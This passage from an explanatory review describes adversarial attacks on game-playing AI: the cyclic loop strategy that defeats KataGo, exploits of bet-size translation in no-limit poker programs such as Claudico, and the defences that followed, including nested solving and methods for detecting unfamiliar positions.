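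Playing strangely is not enough to beat KataGo, and the cyclic adversary learned a much more specific strategy. Wang and colleagues wrote simple programs that played random moves, worked around the edge, traced a spiral or mirrored KataGo's moves. Almost all of them lost every game against the defended version of KataGo, even when it played without search.

### From a dead group to a capture

*Game analysis*, a page by the same researchers, describes one game between the adversary, playing White, and the defended KataGo, playing Black with 1,600 visits. White's opening moves were poor, and by move 9 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%. A strong human player would also have been happy with Black's position.

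At move 20, the adversary, playing White, began building a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group was dead, and the adversary built one like it in game after game. Elsewhere White played near the edges, on the second and third lines, and left the centre to KataGo. Pelrine, who analysed the game, suspected that this helped White later. KataGo was strong enough in the centre to ignore several White moves there, and it did.

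At move 74, White started to use its dead stones. KataGo, playing Black, had to surround them to keep them dead, and over the next hundred or so moves White surrounded KataGo's stones in turn. KataGo's group in the top left closed into a loop around the dead stones, cut off from the rest of its stones. KataGo could still have saved the group with a simple move until White played move 189. The game went on for another 109 moves, and White won by 83.5 points.

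This sequence requires almost no moves from KataGo that are unusual for it. Surrounding a weak enemy group and ignoring a small threat when far ahead are both ordinary good play. These replies have high probability in the formula for $P_{\text{adv}}$, and the adversary gets them by giving up most of the board.

As a result, the adversary wins or loses by wide margins. *Cyclic attack*, another of the researchers' pages, lists ten games at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5.

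Pelrine examined ten games that the adversary lost to KataGo at 1,600 visits and found a loop, or a loop one stone short of closing, in all of them. In four, the adversary could have captured the group at once or on its next turn but let it escape, sometimes because its search had wrongly predicted that KataGo would not defend. In the other six, KataGo broke out of the encirclement, usually with moves that would have made sense anyway for a player protecting a large lead. Ten games are a small sample, but they suggest that the adversary could reliably get KataGo to build the loop at this level and that its difficulty was in finishing the capture.

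The adversary needs room to form a loop. It made loops only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger, and it won only at those sizes.

### How the strategy changed during training

The adversary learned to make loops without being told to, and Wang and colleagues did not know about the weakness until after they had trained the adversary. To see how the strategy had emerged, a Go expert on the team reviewed sample games from about every tenth of the 545-million-step training run.

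Early on, the adversary consistently beat only the weakest victim, and the expert could find no plan behind the wins. By about 220 million steps it was beating the strongest network when that network played without search, though mostly without using loops. It drew KataGo into forming a huge group with few liberties, then surrounded that group with kos and single stones in atari. KataGo often filled one of its last two liberties to connect two groups, which let the adversary capture everything. This trick was too shallow to work against search, and the adversary still lost nearly every game to KataGo at 4,096 visits.

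The adversary began to rely mainly on loops at about 270 million training steps. For a long time its traps were too short to beat KataGo at 4,096 visits, because those wins seemed to require a decisive mistake at least three moves before the capture. The adversary set deeper traps and started winning consistently against a searching victim only towards the end of training, at around 500 million steps. A tester who had stopped at 400 million steps might have concluded that moderate search made KataGo safe.

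As the adversary improved against strong networks, it got worse against the weakest one. The expert saw no sign that the weakest network detected the danger. It made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group. The stronger networks' skill in ordinary games made them easier to steer in this respect, because they played more efficiently and so gave the adversary the replies it needed.

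### Transfer to other programs and to people

Small differences in play could explain the cyclic adversary's low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. If a different program makes each of the ten required replies 75% of the time instead of 90%, the chance of completing the line falls from 35% to less than 6%.

Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF used 80,000. At those settings, both beat KataGo with 128 visits more often than not. Winning even one game in twenty against programs this strong is more than the best human professionals could normally hope for, but it is far below 97%. The attack did not always transfer well, even between versions of KataGo. An adversary that could beat the strongest network did well against a fairly advanced earlier network but badly against a very early one.

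People transfer the attack better because they can adapt during the game. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. In a game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, Pelrine, as White, had set up the inner group by move 36. By move 95, Black's best move was to fill the missing part of the loop, so even the correct move led KataGo further into the trap. White had surrounded the loop by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210, when it could no longer save any of the stones.

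Pelrine lost one of the 15 KGS games mentioned earlier. The loop attack worked in that game too, but the KataGo-based program JBXKata005 had enough points elsewhere to win. The attacker has to hold enough of the board for the capture to decide the game. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start. With that advantage, a top professional would almost never lose to anyone. Against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, Pelrine won six of nine games.

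Other players have since beaten KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF, FineArt and Sai in the same way. The forum thread *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* gives a rough recipe. The attacker can start from dead stones inside the program's territory and fill the surrounding group's liberties, even if a count suggests that the attacker will lose the race. The program tends to answer with small, slack moves elsewhere.

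Most people are less reliable at this than the trained adversary. A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* said this was because few players have practised enough to memorise how to stop a particular program from accidentally getting in the way. The same commenter noticed that people are better at the end, because once they have a winning position they usually shut off every escape, while the adversary leaves escapes that would work if its opponent saw them.

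A separate attack on AlphaZero suggests that KataGo is not a special case. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers and colleagues trained opponents against a private replica of AlphaZero, using a similar method that also consulted the victim's policy during search and gradually raised the victim's visits. Their opponent won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 visits. The significance of these win rates depends on the replica's strength, which outsiders cannot test. Wang and colleagues' estimates from published matches ranged from the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly above the best human. The result supports the claim that a strong self-play program can be exploitable, but it is weaker evidence about clearly superhuman play and does not establish that loops were involved.

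### Reachable positions and constructed boards

Finding a position that a program misplays is much easier if nobody has to reach it in a game. The board that Wang and colleagues constructed, described earlier, looks nothing like a position from a real game, and there is no reason to think an opponent could reach it against KataGo.

Lan and colleagues took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that should make no difference, usually inside territory that already belonged to one player. They used a stronger KataGo, with 800 visits, to check that the extra stones had not changed who was winning. They counted the attack as a success if the program under test then chose a move that cut its winning chances by at least 50 percentage points.

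Adding two stones to positions from 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games made KataGo blunder at least once in every game when it used 25 visits, and in 13 games when it used 50. Adding one stone worked in 15 games at 25 visits and in four at 50. An attack succeeded if it found one blunder among a game's candidate positions, which numbered about 600,000 on average, so these figures are not error rates for typical positions. Amateur players who saw the original move for comparison recognised 70% of a sample of blunders by search-based programs as mistakes.

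The extra stones in these examples depend on the victim's own moves. The program under test is to move, so it must have made the move before last, which was either a pass or a useless stone. The probability of that move is one of the victim's factors in the formula for $P_{\text{adv}}$. For a strong program it may be close to zero, and an adversary cannot raise it. Wang and colleagues made this objection and added that an attacker who could dictate the victim's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

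The move history also seems to cause some of the errors directly. KataGo's network receives the most recent moves as well as the stones on the board, and Lan and colleagues found that it relied too heavily on those moves. When they averaged its policy with its policy for the same board with the recent moves in a different order, the success rate of the one-stone attack on the network without search fell from 84% to 58%. In a real game the last few moves would usually be more sensible, so some of these blunders might disappear.

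Lan and colleagues acknowledged that they had found bad positions but no systematic way to lead a program into them, and they suggested training an opponent to do so. Constructed boards are still useful starting points. Wang and colleagues began their project after Michael Dennis, one of the team, built a board that KataGo misplayed.

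## Unusual bet sizes in poker programs

In no-limit poker, players choose how much to bet, so a single bet can put a program in an unfamiliar position, whereas an adversary in Go may need a hundred moves to do the same to KataGo. The leading poker programs of the early 2010s had learned a simplified game with only a few bet sizes, and their designers knew that it left out all other sizes.

### The simplified game

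Most of this research uses heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a game for two players. Before each hand, one player puts a small blind into the pot and the other puts in a big blind, which is twice as large. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear over the course of four betting rounds. On each turn, a player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise by any amount up to all their remaining chips, which is called going all-in. If nobody folds, the better hand wins.

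When the big blind is 100 chips and each player has 20,000, the first raise can be any whole number from 200 to 20,000. In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) estimate that the full game has $10^{161}$ decision points. The version with fixed bet sizes has $10^{13}$, and researchers had essentially solved it by 2015.

Designers of no-limit poker programs simplified the game by limiting bets to a short list of sizes, a method called betting abstraction. *A heads-up no-limit Texas Hold'em poker player* (Gilpin, Sandholm and Sørensen, 2008) describes one such program, and many researchers adopted a list with only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or go all-in. Most programs also used card abstraction, which groups similar hands together. An algorithm then played the simplified game against itself until its strategy, called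 a blueprint, was close to an equilibrium. An off-tree bet, one whose size is not on the list, never occurs in this training.

Brown and Sandholm noted in *Simultaneous Abstraction and Equilibrium Finding in Games* (2015) that it is hard to know which bet sizes to include without first solving the game, and the game is too large to solve without leaving some out. Adding a size can make a program worse. In *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets*, Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron (2009) tested several lists of bet sizes in Leduc hold'em, a six-card game small enough to compute exploitability exactly. When they added a double-pot bet to a list containing pot-size and all-in bets, the most an opponent could win per hand rose from \$1.04 to \$1.23 in one seat and fell from \$1.44 to \$1.18 in the other. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2013), in *Action Translation in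 Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, found that a program can sometimes improve by including bad actions and leaving out optimal ones.

### A bet treated as the wrong size

The blueprint has no response to an off-tree bet, so the program needs an action translation rule, which treats the bet as one of the sizes in the blueprint. The simplest rule uses the closest size.

A small final-round game shows what can go wrong. The pot is 1, and the bettor has either a certain winner or a certain loser, with equal chances. The bettor knows which, but the defender does not. If the bettor bluffs with a bet of $x$ and the defender calls with probability $c$, the bluff earns on average

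$$(1-c)\cdot 1-c\,x$$

Bluffing breaks even when $c=1/(1+x)$. The defender should therefore call a half-pot bet two thirds of the time, a 0.75-pot bet four sevenths of the time (57%), and a pot-size bet half the time. Suppose the program has learned the exact frequencies only for half-pot and pot-size bets.

If it treats a 0.75-pot bet as a pot-size bet, it folds half the time. A bluff that always loses when called then earns

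$$0.5\times 1-0.5\times 0.75=0.125\text{ pots}$$

The bettor can bet the full pot with every winning hand and 0.75 of the pot with every losing hand. A human opponent would soon notice that the smaller bet is always a bluff. The program still folds half the time to either bet. Since the bettor has a losing hand half the time, the trick gains an average of 0.0625 pots per hand.

The reverse error helps a bettor who has a winning hand. If the program treats the 0.75-pot bet as a half-pot bet, it calls two thirds of the time, and the bettor wins an average of 0.5 pots on top of the existing pot, compared with 0.43 against correct calling. The error becomes much larger when the known sizes are far apart. Suppose the program knows only pot-size and all-in bets, and each player has 100 times the pot left. If it treats a bet of nine pots as a pot-size bet, it calls half the time, and the bettor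 wins an average of 4.5 extra pots instead of 0.9.

#### Measuring the damage

Schnizlein and colleagues tested this weakness in a full-size game with a \$2 big blind and \$1,000 stacks. Their program's model of the game included only the four standard actions. The program compared bet sizes by ratio, so the dividing line between a pot-size bet $p$ and an all-in bet $a$ was $\sqrt{pa}$. With \$4 in the pot and \$998 left, the program would treat a \$63 bet as a \$4 bet.

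One scripted opponent never looked at its cards. It called until the second round, then made the largest bet that the program would treat as pot-size. If the program called, its estimate of the pot was then far too small. In the third round, the opponent made the smallest bet that the program would treat as all-in. The program treated calling as risking its whole stack for a small pot, so it folded too often. If it called and won, the opponent lost less than a full stack.

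This opponent won \$27 per hand, or 13.5 big blinds. The winner of the previous year's poker program competition had beaten the runner-up by \$0.22 per hand. Like the adversary that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, the opponent was a terrible player in general. It lost \$5.66 per hand when the same program used a better translation rule.

A second opponent used the same blueprint as the program but bet larger amounts with its best hands and smaller amounts with the rest, staying within the range that the program treated as the same bet. This opponent won \$5.42 per hand. An attacker does not need the program's code for this, because Schnizlein and colleagues could usually work out within 100 hands how a program grouped bets.

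Unusual bet sizes alone did little harm. Two other opponents followed equilibrium strategies for their own simplified games, with bets of 75% or 125% of the pot, and roughly broke even. The large losses occurred when the opponent chose its bets to exploit the translation rule.

### The pseudo-harmonic rule

A rule with a fixed dividing line treats two nearly equal bets very differently if they fall on opposite sides of the line. Schnizlein and colleagues proposed a better rule, which chooses at random between the two nearest known sizes and is more likely to choose the more similar one. In the final-round game, this rule would treat a 0.75-pot bet as a half-pot bet 40% of the time, and the bluff would earn less than 0.01 pots.

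Against this rule, the card-blind opponent lost money and the second opponent's winnings fell to \$1.50 per hand. In Leduc hold'em, choosing randomly reduced exploitability for all eight lists of bets and from both seats, but never eliminated it.

Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule, the pseudo-harmonic mapping, became the standard. For a bet $x$ between known sizes $A$ and $B$, all measured in pots, the probability of treating it as $A$ is

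$$f(x)=\frac{(B-x)(1+A)}{(B-A)(1+x)}$$

The final-round game explains the formula. The defender should call a bet of $x$ with probability $1/(1+x)$, but the blueprint contains only the frequencies for $A$ and $B$. The program can mix them so that the average is right:

$$f\cdot\frac{1}{1+A}+(1-f)\cdot\frac{1}{1+B}=\frac{1}{1+x}$$

Solving for $f$ gives the rule. With $A=0.5$, $B=1$ and $x=0.75$, $f$ is about 43%. The program then calls four sevenths of the time, so the bluff breaks even on average.

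According to Sandholm (2015), in *Abstraction for Solving Large Incomplete-Information Games*, a translation rule should meet five conditions:

- It leaves a bet alone if the size is already on the list.
- The probability of choosing $A$ falls as the bet moves from $A$ towards $B$.
- Changing the unit of money makes no difference.
- A small change in the bet causes only a small change in the probabilities.
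- A small change in the known sizes also causes only a small change.

None of the rules that researchers had seriously proposed before 2013 met all five conditions. The closest-size rule breaks the fourth at its dividing line and can also break the third. Schnizlein and colleagues counted a check, meaning no bet, as a bet of one chip, which puts the line between a check and a pot-size bet of $p$ chips at $\sqrt{p}$ chips. In a pot of 100 chips, the line is at 10 chips, or 10% of the pot. If each chip is exchanged for ten smaller ones, the line moves to about 3% of the pot, although the bets are worth the same.

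Choosing between $A$ and $B$ in proportion to plain distance also meets all five conditions, but Sandholm reports that this rule is highly exploitable. Suppose again that the program's model includes only pot-size and all-in bets, with 100 pots left, and someone bets 50.5 pots. The plain-distance rule treats this as a pot-size bet half the time, so the program calls about 25% of the time and a bettor with a winning hand collects almost 13 pots on average. The pseudo-harmonic rule treats it as a pot-size bet only 2% of the time, and the same bettor collects just under one pot on average.

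In three small games, the pseudo-harmonic rule was less exploitable than earlier translation rules. It also played well against programs from the 2012 Annual Computer Poker Competition, and most leading teams adopted it. Even so, Sandholm described translation as a significant weakness that left the best programs highly exploitable.

### Claudico and the wrong pot size

The formula is exact only for a single bet at the end of a hand. If more betting follows, the program also has to track the pot size, and it records the size implied by the substituted bet instead of the actual bet. This error can grow with every later bet.

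Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, used the pseudo-harmonic rule when it played four top professionals in April and May 2015. Ganzfried (2015), one of its creators, reports in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition* that the professionals won 732,713 chips over 80,000 hands, or about 0.092 big blinds per hand. The result was statistically significant at the 90% level but not at 95%.

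In one hand, Claudico folded an ace and a four of the same suit in the first betting round after putting in almost 10,000 of its 20,000 chips. It had translated a raise to a smaller size and was acting as if it had put in about 7,000. At the real pot size, calling required only about a 25% chance of winning, and Claudico had about 33% against its opponent's hand.

In another hand, a professional made a raise slightly below the smallest size on Claudico's list. The rule had about a 3% chance of treating the raise as a call, and this time it did. Claudico therefore greatly underestimated the pot and later folded a strong hand after committing about three quarters of its chips.

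Ganzfried and Doug Polk, one of the professionals, went through both hands and agreed that Claudico's choices would have been reasonable if the pot had been the size it assumed. A better formula would not remove this problem, because any short list of bet sizes leaves gaps, and the program has to round a bet that falls in a gap up or down. Some University of Alberta programs tried to correct the mismatch in pot size by making a bet they would not otherwise have made, but this means deliberately choosing a worse action.

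Ganzfried understood Polk to regard this as Claudico's biggest weakness. Two hands and an expert's opinion are not enough to determine how much of the 0.092 big blinds came from translation, since the professionals also found other faults. In the last betting round, Claudico instead recalculated its strategy during play using the correct pot size, and Polk thought this was the strongest part of its game.

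### Local best response

In the 2016 competition, average margins among the top three programs were less than 0.02 big blinds per hand, which suggested that the best programs were close to perfect. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, developed a way to test, with little computation, how much a program could lose to an opponent who knew its strategy.

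Their method, local best response, tracks the probability that the program holds each possible pair of private cards. It starts with equal probabilities. Each time the program acts, the method looks up how often the program would take that action with each pair, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then scores each possible bet $a$ by

$$U(a)=F\,P+(1-F)\big[w\,(P+a)-(1-w)(q+a)\big]$$

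where $P$ is the pot, $q$ is the amount needed to call, $F$ is the probability that the program folds to the bet, and $w$ is the chance of winning against the hands it keeps. The formula assumes that nobody bets again. The method chooses the highest-scoring action, or folds if every score is negative.

The method plays crudely but legally, so its average winnings are a lower bound on its opponent's exploitability. It did best when it only checked or called in the first two rounds, because otherwise it bet too much before it had enough information.

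Lisý and Bowling first restricted the method to bet sizes that the programs' strategies covered, then allowed all-in bets and 55 other sizes ranging from 5% of the pot to about 95 times the pot.

| Program | Loss with familiar sizes (big blinds per hand) | Loss with 56 sizes (big blinds per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 4.74 | 5.06 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4.79 | 4.68 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4.02 | 3.76 |
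| Act1 2016 | 2.60 | 3.30 |

Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the 2016 competition. Lisý and Bowling did not know these two programs' exact lists of bet sizes, so the familiar sizes for them are pot-size and all-in bets, which the programs almost always included. Against its worst opponent, each program would lose at least four times as much as a player who folds every hand, which loses 0.75 big blinds per hand.

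Card abstraction was a larger problem than unusual bets, which caused only a minority of this loss. When the method could use other bet sizes, Hyperborean 2013 lost only about 7% more and Hyperborean 2014 lost no more. The method can also win less with more options, as it did against Slumbot, because a bet that looks best one step ahead may turn out badly.

Lisý and Bowling separated the effect of missing bet sizes from that of card abstraction by testing a program that used no card abstraction but knew only pot-size and all-in bets. An exact best response using those sizes won 0.09 big blinds per hand against it. Local best response with 56 sizes won 2.40, so off-tree bets made the program at least 27 times as exploitable. With random translation, the program still lost 1.98. Local best response won 1.85 with only four added sizes (the minimum bet and two, four and eight times the pot).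 However, the program knew unusually few bet sizes, and one that knew more might lose much less.

Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition, but Act1 had the lower measured loss in the table. The competition results were misleading because games between similar programs contain few of the one-sided deviations an opponent could exploit.

### Solving the rest of the hand during play

A program can avoid translation by calculating a new response to the actual bet. This is harder in poker than in Go, where the board alone is enough to work out the best move. Poker has hidden cards, so the right response also depends on what the opponent could have done instead.

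Brown and Sandholm demonstrate this with a coin toss that only the first player sees. The first player can sell the coin, which earns 0.50 on average for heads and loses 0.50 for tails, or ask the second player to guess. The first player earns 1 if the guess is wrong and loses 1 if it is correct. The second player should guess heads 25% of the time. If the selling prices for heads and tails are swapped, the second player should guess heads 75% of the time, even though the guessing game itself has not changed.

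The simplest approach assumes that both players have followed the blueprint so far. An opponent who hasn't can exploit the new strategy. In one test, this assumption increased a program's exploitability from 0.041 to 0.397 big blinds per hand, but it worked well in most other tests.

Safe solving gives the opponent an imaginary choice for each hand it might hold. It can either play on or take the amount it would have earned by playing optimally against the blueprint. If the new strategy were worse than the blueprint against some of those hands, the opponent would play on with them, so the program has to defend against all of them. This guarantees that the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint.

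#### Nested solving

Brown and Sandholm responded to off-tree bets with a method they called nested solving. When the opponent bets an unfamiliar size, the program builds a new game that starts after that exact bet, with the correct pot. It solves this game so that, as far as possible, the opponent gains nothing by choosing the unfamiliar size over a familiar one. If another unfamiliar bet follows, the program repeats the process.

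The strict guarantee does not apply to the new bet, because the blueprint has no reply to it that could serve as a comparison. The program instead estimates what the opponent could have earned with familiar sizes. Brown and Sandholm proved that, in games without private actions, if these estimates are off by at most $\Delta$, one version of the method has exploitability at most $2\Delta$ above the lowest achievable by changing only the solved parts.

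A blueprint's value estimates can be good even when the blueprint itself is a poor strategy. In a smaller form of hold'em, a blueprint was computed from an abstraction only 0.02% of the size of the full game. An opponent could win 0.112 big blinds per hand from one player's strategy, but the estimated value of the game was 0.035, close to the true value of 0.037.

Another experiment used the same bet sizes as the earlier example. One player could bet 0.5, 0.75 or 1 pot, and the other player's program had never encountered the 0.75-pot bet. Neither side used card abstraction.

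| Response to the 0.75-pot bet | Exploitability (big blinds per hand) |
|---|---|
| Pseudo-harmonic translation | 1.465 |
| Nested solving, least successful version | 0.150 |
| Nested solving, most successful version | 0.119 |

The pseudo-harmonic rule is perfect against this bet in the final-round game. When more betting could follow, a single missing size between two known ones made it lose almost one and a half big blinds per hand. Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, had called for smaller no-limit games in which researchers could isolate translation errors, and this experiment isolated them with an exact calculation.

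#### Libratus, DeepStack and Pluribus

In January 2017, Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus beat four top professionals by 0.147 big blinds per hand over 120,000 hands in a 20-day match. It used nested solving from the third betting round onwards. In the first two rounds it relied on a blueprint with a longer list of bet sizes, and still had to translate bets that were not on the list. Each night of the match, a separate part of the system calculated responses to some of the missing sizes the professionals had used and added them to the blueprint, so a gap that a player found one day might be gone the next.

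Libratus differed from Claudico in many ways, so the change from losing by 0.092 big blinds per hand to winning by 0.147 does not measure the benefit of nested solving. The 0.75-pot experiment is better evidence because everything else stayed the same.

DeepStack, whose developers included Lisý and Bowling, used a similar method in all four rounds. Before every action, it solved a new game from the actual pot, looking only a limited distance ahead. Neural networks estimated the value of positions beyond that point. They had learned from randomly generated poker situations, so their training did not depend on how a program usually bets.

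In the developers' tests, local best response failed to win against DeepStack. This is encouraging but weak evidence that DeepStack is hard to exploit, because the method can lose even to a program that is exploitable. When it used only the bet sizes of the program without card abstraction, it lost 0.54 big blinds per hand to that program, although an exact best response won 0.09.

*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) made nested solving practical early in a hand and removed the need for translation there. Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player hold'em in 2019, followed its blueprint in most of the first round and used a limited search afterwards, though it could also search in the first round if a bet was far enough from the known sizes. With six players, even an equilibrium strategy does not guarantee that a player avoids losses, so the two-player measure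 of exploitability does not apply to Pluribus.

### Programs in 2025 and 2026

Recent work builds on these methods. *RL-CFR* (2024) uses reinforcement learning to improve the choice of actions in the simplified game. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) looks for better strategies within safe solving, which guarantees that exploitability will not rise above the blueprint's.

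Another approach is to train a network to play directly. AlphaHoldem, introduced in 2022, learned by playing against a pool of its strongest past versions. Such a network does not need a separately solved blueprint, but if it accepts any bet size as input, its response to a rare size depends on how well it generalises, which is much closer to KataGo's situation.

*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) extended AlphaHoldem to learn from an opponent's earlier hands and added weak, hand-written opponents to its training. In Leduc hold'em, the new agent won about 1 big blind per hand from a group of weak opponents, compared with about 0.5 for an agent trained in the style of AlphaHoldem. The new agent also did well against weak opponents it had not met in training.

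These results do not test unusual bets, because Murgoci and colleagues used two small games, Leduc hold'em and Kuhn poker, that have fixed bet sizes in their standard forms. Their agent is also designed to win more from weak players, which is different from being hard to exploit.

There appears to be no published figure for the exact exploitability of a 2025 or 2026 program in full-size no-limit hold'em. Researchers can calculate exact exploitability for small games, but for the full game they have only lower bounds, such as those from local best response. The figure of 0.119 big blinds per hand comes from a smaller game with one missing bet size, so it is not an estimate for any complete program.

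### Comparing poker with Go

In both poker and Go, a program can do very well against opponents like itself and badly against one that deviates in a particular way. But the gap in a poker blueprint is much easier to find, because its designers have the list of bets it includes and can see which are missing. Wang and colleagues had to train an adversary to find the gap in KataGo.

Unfamiliar positions are also easier to reach in poker than in Go. A Go adversary depends on the victim's replies to reach them, but a poker player with enough chips and a turn to bet can make an off-tree bet whatever the program has done before.

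KataGo can lose a whole game by misjudging one group, but a poker program's mistake may be only in how often it makes a play. Folding to a particular bluff may be correct even against a perfect opponent, and the program may err by folding 50% of the time instead of 43%. An opponent may need thousands of hands to profit reliably from an error like this, although a program that has the pot size badly wrong can lose much more in a single hand.

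Solving the game again works better in poker than in Go because a late-round hand can continue in relatively few ways, and the program can often calculate to the end. KataGo also searches from the exact position, but it cannot search to the end of most games and depends on value estimates.

DeepStack also depends on value estimates, so it could have the same kind of gaps if its random training situations left something out. A poker program with a list of known bet sizes can at least easily recognise an unfamiliar bet, whereas KataGo has no such list of positions to check during a game.

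## Recognising unfamiliar positions during play

A poker program can check whether a bet is on its list of known sizes, but a Go program has no such list. It needs a detector that gives each position $s$ a score $z(s)$ and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The score should be high for kinds of position that were rare in training, and low for the many new positions that resemble familiar ones. The alarm must also come early enough for the program to respond. In the adversary's game described earlier, KataGo could save its looped group only until move 189.

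If someone has already found a gap, a simple rule may be enough to detect it. The flood fill from the section on counting could check for large loops after every move with very little computation, but it would miss any other gap. The methods below are meant to flag gaps that nobody has identified.

A program cannot recognise unfamiliar positions from its own win estimate. KataGo's estimate stays above 99% for most of the games it loses to the cyclic adversary, and many familiar positions have estimates near 50% because the game is close.

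### Chance and lack of data

A win estimate mixes two kinds of uncertainty. The first comes from chance. Go itself has no random element, but self-play games from the same position can end differently because the program picks some moves at random, and more training does not remove this randomness. The second, epistemic uncertainty, comes from a lack of data, and more training can reduce it.

Suppose $M$ networks all fit the training data, and network $m$ gives Black a winning probability of $p_m$. If $\bar p$ is their average, the total uncertainty about the result splits into two parts:

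$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\frac1M\sum_m p_m(1-p_m)+\frac1M\sum_m(p_m-\bar p)^2$$

The variance of the predicted outcome has a chance part and an epistemic part. If four networks all give 50%, the chance part is 0.25 and the epistemic part is 0. If two give 0% and two give 100%, the chance part is 0 and the epistemic part is 0.25. The average is 50% in both cases, so a single network's output of 50% could reflect either kind of uncertainty.

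Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, also measure epistemic uncertainty by the variance among predictions that fit the data. They point out that knowing the rules does not remove this uncertainty. AlphaZero can work out exactly which position follows each move, but it still learns its value estimates from a limited set of games.

### Density of activations

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) found evidence in simulated robots that an adversary can leave a trace in its victim's activations. In *Adversarial Policies*, they attacked agents that had learned two-player physical games by playing against older versions of their opponents. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The adversary, playing as the blocker, never stood up and won 86% of games by lying on the ground in contorted positions, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

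The researchers recorded 128 activations from the victim's policy network at each of 20,000 moments of play against a normal opponent. They then fitted a density model made of 20 bell-shaped clusters:

$$p(h)=\sum_{k=1}^{20}w_k\,\mathcal N(h;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, and $w_k$, $\mu_k$ and $\Sigma_k$ are the weight, centre and shape of cluster $k$. A detector would use $z=-\log p(h)$, which is high when the activations are unlike those in normal play.

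The adversary produced the least likely activations of any opponent, but an opponent that moved at random came close. Random play won less than 1% of games in the blocking game and in sumo wrestling, so unfamiliar activations do not always signal danger. In sumo between humanoid robots, two normal opponents left out of the model's fitting data produced activations as unlikely as random play did. A threshold that flagged the random opponent there would also have raised false alarms against normal ones.

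Researchers could try the same method on KataGo. Wang and colleagues found that closing a loop changes a few channels in layer 26 across the whole board, which a density model might detect. But that layer has 92,416 activations on a full-sized board, far too many for this kind of density model. Researchers would have to compress them first, which could discard the few channels that matter.

### A benchmark from 2026

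*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulation in which an agent lands a spacecraft. It fitted each detector to 30 normal flights, then tested it on 20 flights for each of nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors or a stuck engine.

The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen moment after the fault gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

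| Detector | What raises the score | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic dynamics model | The next state differs from the predicted one | 0.874 |
| Time-series features | Recent states follow an unusual pattern | 0.839 |
| Kernel density | Few normal states lie nearby | 0.730 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several models predict different next states | 0.720 |
| Autoencoder | A network reconstructs the state poorly | 0.705 |
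| Mahalanobis distance | The state is far from the average, allowing for normal variation | 0.649 |
| Lyapunov divergence | Similar flights drift apart unusually fast | 0.539 |
| Cumulative sum | Small deviations add up over time | 0.495 |

The type of fault mattered as much as the choice of detector. The best detector scored 0.999 on sensor noise but only 0.697 when the sensors reported states from a few steps earlier. Each delayed state is normal in itself, so a detector that looks at single states will miss the fault. The gift attack on KataGo is similarly hard to detect, because the shape on the board is common and the danger comes from the moves that led to it.

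The Lyapunov detector seemed to work until Mittag and colleagues compared moments from the same point in each flight. Its score changed as a flight went on, even when nothing was wrong. A test in Go would need the same control, since a position at move 200 looks different from one at move 20 whether or not it contains a loop.

LunarLander has no opponent, so these figures are weak evidence of how the detectors would rank in Go. The top method also does not transfer directly. The rules of Go determine the board after each move exactly, so a Go version would have to predict the opponent's moves. Adversaries do make moves that self-play would rarely choose, but so do human beginners, whom KataGo beats easily, so unlikely moves alone would not show that KataGo is in danger of losing.

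### Disagreement among networks

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately, often on different samples of the data. The epistemic part of the earlier formula gives the detector's score. With value estimates $v_m$ and average $\bar v$, it is

$$z(s)=\frac1M\sum_m(v_m-\bar v)^2$$

The idea is that the networks agree where they had plenty of data and generalise in different ways where they did not. Large loops are a hard case for this method because, as described earlier, independently trained Go networks make the same mistake about them. If $v^*$ is the correct value, the networks' average squared error is

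$$\frac1M\sum_m(v_m-v^*)^2=(\bar v-v^*)^2+\frac1M\sum_m(v_m-\bar v)^2$$

The detector measures only the last term. If Black is lost and four networks all output 0.98 for Black, the average squared error is 3.92, close to the maximum of 4, and the disagreement is zero. Oren and colleagues' method assumes that predictions are correct on average, and a shared error violates that assumption.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of ensemble disagreement on cyclic positions. The error that ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and MiniGo share suggests that disagreement among those networks would be low.

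However, an ensemble that combines different architectures might notice some loops that an ensemble of similar networks would miss. On Ju and colleagues' 24 cyclic positions, the mean squared errors of the convolutional and hybrid networks correspond to typical errors of about 1.61 and 1.03. Their predictions must therefore have differed by at least 0.57 in root mean square, on a scale from −1 to 1. This disagreement is only useful as a warning if the two networks differ much less on ordinary positions, and there is no published figure for that.

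A researcher could test this with little effort by running several existing networks on the closed and open loops from the paired tests, and on ordinary positions from the same stage of the game, then comparing how much the networks disagree on each. Networks trained before and after KataGo added cyclic positions would probably disagree strongly, but that ensemble exists only because someone had already found the gap.

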